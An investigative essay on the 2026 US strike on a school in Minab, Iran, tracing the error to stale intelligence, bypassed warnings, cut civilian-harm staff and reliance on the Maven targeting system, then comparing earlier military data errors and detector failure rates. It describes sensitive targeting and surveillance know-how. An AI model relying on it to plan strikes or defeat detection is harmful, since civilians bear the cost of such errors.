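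Accounts also differ on how the building was described in the record. According to early CNN reporting, carried in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, produced the strike coordinates from outdated DIA information about the naval base. The Washington Post's sources, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the school building was itself on a US target list, and one said the military had identified it as a factory. A factory and a naval building are different kinds of target with different justifications. Without the record, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether one source misremembered or the military held two conflicting descriptions.

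### The days before the strike

In the final days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or on average at least one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target beforehand, but the officials told Bloomberg that the order also shortened the time for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed list and judging whether each target suited the operation's aims. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's finding that Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes.

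Some of the Iran records carried built-in warnings about their age, and three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed them. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, reports that senior officials received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", but the targets went on the strike list anyway. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

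These warnings were separate from the analyst's note, which described a change at one site and which the commanders did not see. The warnings did reach the commanders, but an age warning means only that nobody has checked a record for a long time. It would have given a commander who read it a reason to order a new look at the site, but it would not have indicated that a school was there.

CNN did not report how many records carried a warning. If only a few dozen did, disregarding the warnings saved little time and was very hard to defend. If nearly all did, heeding them would have meant rechecking the whole list or postponing the attack, and the list could also have contained many more errors. The number of wrong records among the first day's targets is unknown.

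The military had a procedure that should have caught the error shortly before the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it, drawing on interviews with former military leaders. A site like the Minab compound is a deliberate target, which planners select in advance from a list the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list. Then, 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers check again that each target is legitimate. If they notice an anomaly, they can request computer-vision software that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel and marks what has changed.

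The software compares old and new pictures only after a person becomes suspicious, but a person who sees only the old picture has no reason to be suspicious. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison for Minab.

It is also uncertain how binding the recheck was. The Decoder describes target vetting, the step that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, as optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting in the opening strikes of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common during operations. He thought the mistake was stopping there, because the first image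 is only the start of a targeter's work. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had built teams to look for this kind of mistake. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed whether civilians were likely to be there and worked out less dangerous ways to strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists such teams among the improvements US forces had made in recent years, along with using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target is lawful before approving a strike.

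According to Straight Arrow News' summary of ProPublica's reporting, about 200 people once worked on this mission, some 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former personnel told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated around 90 percent of the mission and left most commands with no more than one adviser. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*, a March article from Straight Arrow News, also gives the 90 percent figure and cites a US official for the single remaining post at Centcom.

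No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the attack, officials in the investigation told Bloomberg. If ten people had split 1,000 targets over the last 48 hours and worked without a break, each could have spent about 29 minutes per target. One person working alone would have had less than three minutes per target. Since the school was on Google Maps, 29 minutes should have been enough to find it, and even three might have been if the reviewer opened the map. In practice, a team would have started weeks earlier and concentrated on targets near civilians. The cuts removed a chance to find the school, though nobody can show that the missing staff would have found it.

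The shortage went beyond these teams. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### The strike, the missiles and the death toll

The missiles hit the two-storey school in the first few hours of the war, while parents were hurrying there to take their children home. The New York Times (2026) assembled satellite pictures, social media posts and verified videos, which indicate that a precision strike severely damaged the building at about the same time as the attacks on the naval base. A second wave struck the base within around two hours. The accuracy of the hit on the school suggests that somebody had entered the building's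 coordinates, rather than that a guidance fault had caused a missile to stray from the base.

The evidence for US responsibility is strong and largely public. Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency posted a video of a Tomahawk striking the base beside the school that day, and the Times verified it. Just Security cites Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators that geolocated such footage, and munitions experts who found the photographed fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate that missile. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that US forces were attacking targets in the south while Israel concentrated on missile sites in the west.

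President Trump first blamed Iran. He later said he wasn't certain who was responsible, then that he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours that it was a US strike.

The number of missiles is less certain. Bloomberg's sources count two Tomahawks, which hit the building and its grounds. Just Security describes a second strike that hit a room in the school directly and a third that probably landed close by. A munitions consultant who studied the early pictures for Reuters concluded only that there were multiple strikes, simultaneous or nearly so, on the school and the base together. The counts may differ because the two sites are side by side and people assign a missile that landed between them to different sites.

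The death tolls differ too. *پنتاگون در ساعات اول حمله میناب از نقش آمریکا آگاه بود*, a report in the hardline Iranian daily Kayhan, cites another figure from Fars, an Iranian news agency.

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Total dead | Children or pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Reuters | not given | 150 |
| Iranian state media | The Philadelphia Inquirer | at least 175 | "many" |
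| Iranian state media | KSL | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Fars | Kayhan | 168 | about 120 |
| Amnesty International | Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Pentagon investigators | Los Angeles Times | more than 150 | at least 123 |

The number 168 appears once as the total death toll and once as the number of children killed. Someone may have mistaken the total for a count of children, although nothing published proves it. Fars, Amnesty and the Pentagon investigators, who have very different interests, all put the number of children killed at about 120. Their totals range from just over 150 to 168.

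### The dispute over AI's part

Within days, many people suspected that AI was to blame. The Pentagon was in a public quarrel with Anthropic, whose language model Claude is used in Maven, and reports had already linked Claude to the capture of Venezuela's president. In March, according to Gizmodo, officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable. At that point, investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had passed from the DIA to Centcom.

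Albergotti's sources, former officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. They argue that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that people had put on a list long before. This is a good answer to one charge against AI, that a vision model labelled the school a barracks, but no published account makes that charge.

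Staff did, however, enter the site into Maven before the attack, along with many other potential targets, 24ur reports. Klare notes that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has established whether the school was among them. If it was, the software ranked a site that people had already described wrongly. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, says that humans made the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

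Bloomberg reports that investigators faulted some Centcom personnel for relying too heavily on Maven and expecting it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It's unclear why they expected this. The danger is that staff who believe the software checks for stale records will take the absence of an alert as a sign that a record is sound. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the broader tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt. One official in the inquiry told Bloomberg that they had learned from Minab never to be too confident in their intelligence, according to Focus' *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian report.

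Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that it saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Zee News also finds no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. Both statements are compatible with the investigators' complaint, because software can work as specified while its users believe that it does more. If that happened here, the remaining question is who told the users what the software did.

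After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for factors that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many there were, how serious they were, or how many false alarms the functions raised. The additions suggest that such checks were feasible and that Maven lacked them, at least in this form, when Centcom's staff were relying on them.

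Whether these functions would have saved the school depends on which data they can reach, and no account specifies whether the tool with the 2019 note was among Maven's sources. If it was, a program could have compared the note with the database entry and reported the conflict. Otherwise, Maven could not have used the note, which the commanders did not see either. Some targeting experts propose a comparison with public maps, which would not have needed the note but would work only where the maps are accurate and an enemy hasn't labelled a depot as a school.

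Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would be unlikely to make this error because software can take in far more information than human reviewers and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. That is a reasonable case for building such a check, but it has little bearing on the system Centcom was using in February.

Others argue that the software multiplies the effect of old mistakes. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from the German technology outlet Heise, reports the argument that Maven adopted the wrong classification and passed it on without verification, at a speed that can come at the expense of careful review. Arithmetic supports part of this. If one record in a hundred is wrong, a staff that processes 100 targets in a day will have one wrong target on its list, and a staff that processes 1,000 will have ten. The records are no less accurate than before, but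 more of the wrong ones reach the point of attack on the same day. If the pace also shortens the checks, a larger share of them will get through.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) holds the department responsible and compares Minab with earlier US strikes on civilians in Afghanistan. Her position is broadly consistent with the multiplier argument, because the Pentagon chose the pace, cut the staff, kept the old database and decided to use Maven under those conditions.

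The evidence is strongest on the origin of the error. People classified the site and failed to correct the entry, and sources told several independent news organisations that outdated intelligence was used. The claim of overreliance on AI is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials in one investigation. Officials in a military inquiry may also find it convenient to share the blame with a contractor's product, and the contractor has good reason to reject that blame. Even if the claim is true, it does not establish whether the same staff, with the same deadline but without Maven, would have checked the site or simply attacked fewer targets.

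### The investigation and the UN finding

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. Staff completed both stages for Minab within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

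A US official gave CNN a different explanation: the Pentagon's internal investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage, and the two could not run at the same time. CNN's sources disagreed, and one said the Pentagon was doing "damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted the president's claim that US strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

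The delay had practical as well as political consequences. According to the sources, Centcom let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases. The faults behind the Minab strike may have been widespread in those databases, but the people best placed to avoid a similar strike did not have the details.

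In mid-September a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, at Minab and at Lamerd. It found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that the US had not adequately verified that its targets were military, as the law of war requires. It classed the Minab strike as an indiscriminate attack. Kayhan, a partisan newspaper whose wording should be treated with caution, also quotes the mission as saying that the US knew of a considerable risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The age warnings in CNN's account would be relevant to such a finding, because a commander who overrides a warning has been told of the risk. The White House rejected the mission's report. The mission has no power to decide criminal guilt, which is a matter for courts.

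The general submitted an initial version of the Pentagon's report to Centcom in April, according to members of Congress. A US official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (Bloomberg, carried by The Straits Times) reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although officials had for months described it as nearly complete. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. By late November 2026 there was still no news of the report's publication.

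## Other military errors traced to bad data, 1988 to 2024

Governments have published inquiries into several military errors before Minab that began with bad data. The earliest of these errors occurred in 1988, decades before Project Maven. In most cases, someone on the same side already had the correct information.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas towards Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis system, then the most advanced air-defence radar and computer system at sea, recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with what the crew remembered for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

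The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. It sent a single identification code throughout, in a mode that airliners use. The ship's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

Fogarty traced the F-14 label to a matching error. An identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but his equipment's window for receiving identification signals stayed over the airfield, which the Iranian air force also used. Atmospheric conditions let signals travel unusually far that day. The supervisor probably received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground and took it for the airliner's. He attached a genuine signal to the wrong object, which is the same error as a bad match in fusion.

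The reported descent is harder to explain. In the last minute, a petty officer kept calling out a falling altitude while the display at his own station showed it rising. Navy medical advisers suggested that stress and his certainty that the aircraft was an F-14 had distorted what he saw. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out the range, which was falling, and that others might have mistaken it for altitude. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain, William Rogers, relied on what people told him. His air-defence adviser did not check the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude.

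A reused track number may also have contributed. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, and the computers then switched to 4131, the number a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had assigned. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's history office, the system reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

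Fogarty did not blame the track number. He found that 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but that does not settle whether somebody looked up the airliner's old number, 4474. His timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the missiles hit. By then, that number referred to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Vincennes later reported that its "F-14" had been flying at 445 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit.

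That evidence is suggestive, but the ship also reported an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matches the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first hit. The tapes do not record what Rogers called up on his own console. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

The captain of Sides correctly decided that the aircraft was an airliner but, Cox writes, did not pass this on because he assumed Vincennes had better information. An officer aboard Vincennes called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor checked the flight schedule but missed the flight's entry, partly because the flight was 27 minutes late and the ship and the schedule used different time zones.

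The commanders who reviewed the inquiry for the U.S. Department of Defense disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft from a partly military airfield was heading straight for the ship and not answering warnings. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

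### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was on duty nearby but did not fire, because its radar was searching the wrong area. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the fault to how the battery's computer handled time.

After a first detection, Patriot predicts where the missile will be next and processes only the radar returns from a window around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so every tick lost a tiny fraction of a second. From GAO's figures, the loss was about 0.0000000954 seconds.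 The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

0.343 s × 2,000 m/s ≈ 687 m

GAO gives a timing error of 0.3433 seconds and a shift of 687 metres in the radar's window, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere it puts the speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift roughly 575 metres. Both shifts are well beyond what the radar could tolerate. Patriot lost a Scud once the window had moved 137 metres, half its width, which took about 20 hours.

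The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. As a result, the computer was subtracting times that contained different errors, which did not cancel out as identical errors would have.

The Army knew of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February and on 21 February warned users about "very long run times", but did not say how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The designers had expected Patriot to move every few hours on a European battlefield. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could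 have reset the clock by switching the system off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 war with Iraq, Patriot batteries fired at friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a US battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to an inquiry summary published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2004, Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The software's rules for identifying these missiles covered types from all over the world and were far broader than the threat from Iraq required.

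The crew, which had about a minute to decide, then sent an electronic identification request and got no answer. Investigators thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and criticised its identification equipment, the poor links between units and operating procedures that relied too much on automation.

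In both shootdowns the software put a friendly aircraft in the wrong class. In the Tornado's case, the missing reply then seemed to confirm the error. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the area. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft and 10 hostile ones pass a battery, the identification equipment fails on 1 percent of the friendly ones, and the hostile ones never answer. Of the 110 silent aircraft, 100 are friendly, so a crew that treated silence as proof of hostility would be wrong about 91 percent of them.

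### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in May 1999, a US B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to hit the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a few hundred metres away. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that this was the only target the CIA picked in the campaign.

The CIA had the directorate's street address but no coordinates. An officer estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets, and the estimate fell on the Chinese embassy's plot. Later checks should have revealed a protected building there, but the records still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) lists three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which showed the embassy's new site or the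 directorate.

USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* records a US official saying, soon after the strike, that the 1997 map showed an unidentified building on the new site and still placed the embassy in the old part of the city. He said any map is out of date within a week of printing, so the military relies on intelligence databases, but these had been wrong too. A reporter there said officials had described a 1992 map that staff reviewed in 1997 and again in 1998. Both reviews came after the embassy had moved. As at Minab, a review could leave an error in place if nobody compared the record with the site.

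In June 1999, Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, gave the Chinese government the US explanation for the embassy bombing. The State Department released the text as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999). According to the German study *Bombardierung der chinesischen Botschaft* (Wagener, 2000), Pickering admitted that US intelligence had since found a 1997 report with the embassy's correct new address. Nobody had asked people in the area about the building.

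The New York Times reported that an analyst had raised concerns before the embassy strike and that, according to the CIA's inspector general, they went unheeded. CIA Director Tenet told Congress that the officers involved had no procedural guidelines for targeting (*CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, 1999). Many Chinese officials continued to suspect that the strike was deliberate.

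### Mosul, 2014

In June 2014 a few thousand Islamic State fighters took Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, from a garrison that was much bigger on paper. In an opinion piece published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, the consultants Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish blame the defeat on bad data. They write that US Central Command expected the Iraqi forces to win, but that the troop counts included "ghost soldiers", men who stayed at home and received half their pay. They cite no document for Central Command's expectation.

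Other accounts support the claim about numbers. That October, Reuters reported that Mosul had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police on paper but 10,000 at best in practice. Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, then announced that an audit had found 50,000 false names in four army divisions. An Iraqi parliamentary inquiry in 2015 blamed his predecessor and more than 30 other officials for the city's fall. Desertion and poor leadership also contributed to the defeat, so accurate numbers might have improved the forecast without saving Mosul.

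Mosul is relevant because decision-support systems also use figures on friendly forces, though it was not a targeting error. The army's own officers supplied the false troop numbers and had a financial reason to keep them high. Every unit's reported strength could match the payroll and still be false. A physical headcount by outsiders would have shown the gap between reported and actual strength.

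### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack with a white Toyota Corolla. Zemari Ahmadi, one of the ten killed in the strike, drove a white Corolla and worked for an American food charity. Drone crews followed him for about eight hours while he ran errands, picked up colleagues and loaded containers into the car. They took the containers for explosives, but security-camera footage later obtained by the New York Times showed him filling containers with water.

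Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law. He also said video showed a child in the strike zone two minutes before the launch.

The drone crews saw Ahmadi's movements correctly, but they interpreted each one in light of the warning. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul, and an aid worker has as much reason as a bomber to load containers. As in the warehouse calculation, an observation that is equally likely under both explanations does not change the odds, so eight hours of such observations should have added almost nothing to the case against him. Said recommended that a separate team challenge the intelligence before such a strike.

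### The reports on Lavender, 2024

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that Israel's army had used a machine-learning targeting system called Lavender in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that engineers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely each was to belong to an armed group. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man.

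The sources said the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. That figure came from a manual check of a random sample of several hundred names, after which the army approved wide use of the lists. Ten percent of 37,000 people is 3,700. If the sample was 300 names, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people.

The true number could lie outside that range. The checkers presumably used much the same intelligence as the software, so both could be wrong about a man who had been given a militant's old phone. The officers also said the army changed the score at which a person counted as a target. A lower cut-off adds weaker cases, so an error rate measured at one setting may not hold at another. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry whom he did not consider militants.

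Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his home. Hours could pass before the bombing, and by then he might have left. One officer said he had often attacked a house when the person was not there, and the strike killed the family instead. The alert was correct when the officers received it, so the error came from the delay, and a new check just before the strike could have caught it. Nobody has published a count of such cases.

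The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the dispute may be over wording, since a database can also produce scores. But the two sides also disagree about how carefully people checked the names, and outsiders cannot inspect the system or its records.

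Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In December 2024 The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order at the start of the war allowed officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike on a fighter. Abraham's sources had described a similar limit for junior militants. In August 2025 +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 dead in all. No independent test of Lavender's accuracy is public, and these totals can't be used to check the 10 percent figure, because strikes on correctly identified fighters also killed the people around them.

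### The cases compared

| Case | Data failure | Part played by software | Correct information elsewhere | What would have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A signal matched to the wrong aircraft, a misreported altitude and perhaps a reused track number | It held the right altitude, but the main screens could not show it | Yes, in the ship's computer and aboard USS Sides | An altitude display on the main screens |
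| Dhahran, 1991 | A growing clock error | It was the direct cause | Yes, in Israeli data | A restart every few hours |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Stale maps and databases, and a guessed position | Databases repeated the old address | Yes, in a 1997 report | A question to anyone who knew the building |
| Patriot, 2003 | Missing identification and a missile category that was too broad | It classified the aircraft as missiles | Probably, among units with a wider view of air traffic | Better links to other units |
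| Mosul, 2014 | Troop numbers inflated by the army's own officers | None reported | Yes, among the officers who took the money | A headcount by outsiders |
| Kabul, 2021 | Innocent acts read as signs of an attack | None reported | Yes, at the charity | A team assigned to argue the innocent explanation |
| Lavender, 2023–24 (disputed) | Wrong names and late location alerts | It scored people, according to the officers; the army denies this | Unknown for most names | Longer checks and a new look before each strike |

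### What cases chosen for their disasters cannot show

Each of these errors did enough damage that somebody investigated or reported it. No one opens an inquiry when a stale record sends a missile into an empty field, or when a crew misreads an altitude but holds its fire, so these cases cannot show how often such faults lead to disaster.

*CIA Picked One NATO Target, Led To Embassy Hit* (Zakaria, 1999) reported that, according to John Hamre, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, the embassy in Belgrade was the only one of 900 targets struck that planners had misidentified while preparing it. That is an error rate of 0.11 percent, but with only one error, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6 percent. The count also includes only this kind of error, and only cases that officials had recognised. Human Rights Watch found that about 500 civilians died in 90 incidents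 in the same campaign.

The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the 2003 Iraq war, with about 60 Patriot units in the field. It estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between aircraft and Patriot units, so even a very rare fault could be expected to kill somebody.

The table can also make these errors look easier to prevent than they were, because correct information existed somewhere in nearly every case. Investigators already knew which target was wrong when they looked for a note that contradicted it. Suppose staff had recorded doubts about 50 of 1,000 targets, and only one target was wrong. Even if that target was among the 50, staff would have had 49 unfounded doubts to check as well. Checking all 50 may well be worth the effort, but an inquiry into a single disaster doesn't show how many other doubts were unfounded.

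The cases also cannot show whether learned systems make more errors than people do. Only Lavender is reported to have been a learned system, and nobody has published an error rate for analysts who chose similar targets by hand. Comparing rates would also leave out scale. If analysts wrongly listed 15 percent of 1,000 people, they would make 150 errors, while software that was wrong about 10 percent of 37,000 people would make 3,700.

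A better estimate requires choosing the strikes before knowing their outcomes. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came close to this in *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017). They visited nearly 150 sites of air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of those cases they could find no Islamic State target nearby, and many of the strikes seemed to rest on poor or outdated intelligence. Their sample covered only part of one campaign, and a fighter who had been in a house might have left no trace. Nobody has published a similar survey comparing strikes planned with and without a learned system.

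## Experiments with image recognition on degraded, unfamiliar and deceptive scenes

Experimenters can change one thing about a picture, such as the weather, and count how many more vehicles a model then misses. Most published experiments use public pictures and openly available detectors, programs that draw a box around each object they find and name it.

A detector can miss an object, mark something that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong name. Recall is the share of real objects it finds, and precision is the share of its marks that are right. Researchers usually combine the two in average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that covers all possible confidence cut-offs. A box counts as right only if it lies close enough to the true one, according to the ratio

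overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

The common score AP50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5. Mean average precision, or mAP, is an average across object types and, in its strict form, also across overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. An mAP of 57 therefore doesn't mean that the detector recognises 57 percent of the vehicles.

### Weather, blur and distance

Bad weather mostly makes detectors miss objects. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested how well detectors from the widely used YOLO family found small drones in the sky, using identical computer-generated scenes in clear and bad weather. Falling leaves had almost no effect, and rain had a moderate one. Snow and fog increased misses the most, but the share of detections that were wrong hardly changed. The weather made the drones too faint to reach the detectors' threshold but did not make other things look like drones.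 *SimD3* (2026) also reports a notable loss of performance in fog and snow in preliminary tests, and attributes it to softer edges and a more confusing background.

An army searching for rocket trucks loses targets when image recognition software misses them. Misses are more dangerous when the software counts civilians, because a street full of people in fog can look empty. An officer who sees few false alarms may also conclude that the system is working normally.

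Blur and electronic noise also make object detectors less accurate. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) tested standard detectors on everyday photographs and street scenes altered with 15 kinds of corruption, including several kinds of blur. The detectors' scores fell to between 30 and 60 percent of their scores on the unaltered images.

Low resolution sets a harder limit because the missing detail is not in the picture. In 1958 the US Army engineer John Johnson measured how much detail people need to detect or identify an object half the time. Across the object's narrowest dimension, they needed about one pair of dark and light lines to detect it, four to tell a tank from a truck, and 6.4 to tell one model of tank from another. A line pair takes at least two pixels, so for a tank 3.5 m wide, seen from above, pixels can be at most 1.75 m for detection, 44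 cm for the type and 27 cm for the model. Software can use shadows or surroundings differently from people, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what a detector needs. Still, they show why a picture may be sharp enough to find a vehicle but too coarse to establish whose it is.

### Maven's reported recognition rates

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the military's Maven system did so about 60 percent of the time. In snow, Maven's rate could fall to 30 percent. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's history of Maven, reports that in earlier operations, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

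| Setting | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, from December 2017 | About 80 percent accuracy on people, vehicles and building types after a week | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus, from Manson's book |
| Afghanistan | 70 percent success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| The Philippines | 30 percent success | *Point, click, destroy* |
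| Tanks, reported in 2024 | Maven about 60 percent, soldiers 84 percent | Bloomberg |
| Tanks in snow, reported in 2024 | Maven down to 30 percent | Bloomberg |

The early figures may seem to contradict each other only because they measure different things. Suppose a scene holds 100 vehicles and the software makes 180 marks, 80 of them on real vehicles. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its marks are wrong. The accounts may also describe different places and versions of the software.

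None of these reports specifies how many pictures the comparison used, who chose them or how long the soldiers had. Bloomberg's figures include no rate for soldiers in snow, so they can't show whether snow widened the gap or hurt both sides equally.

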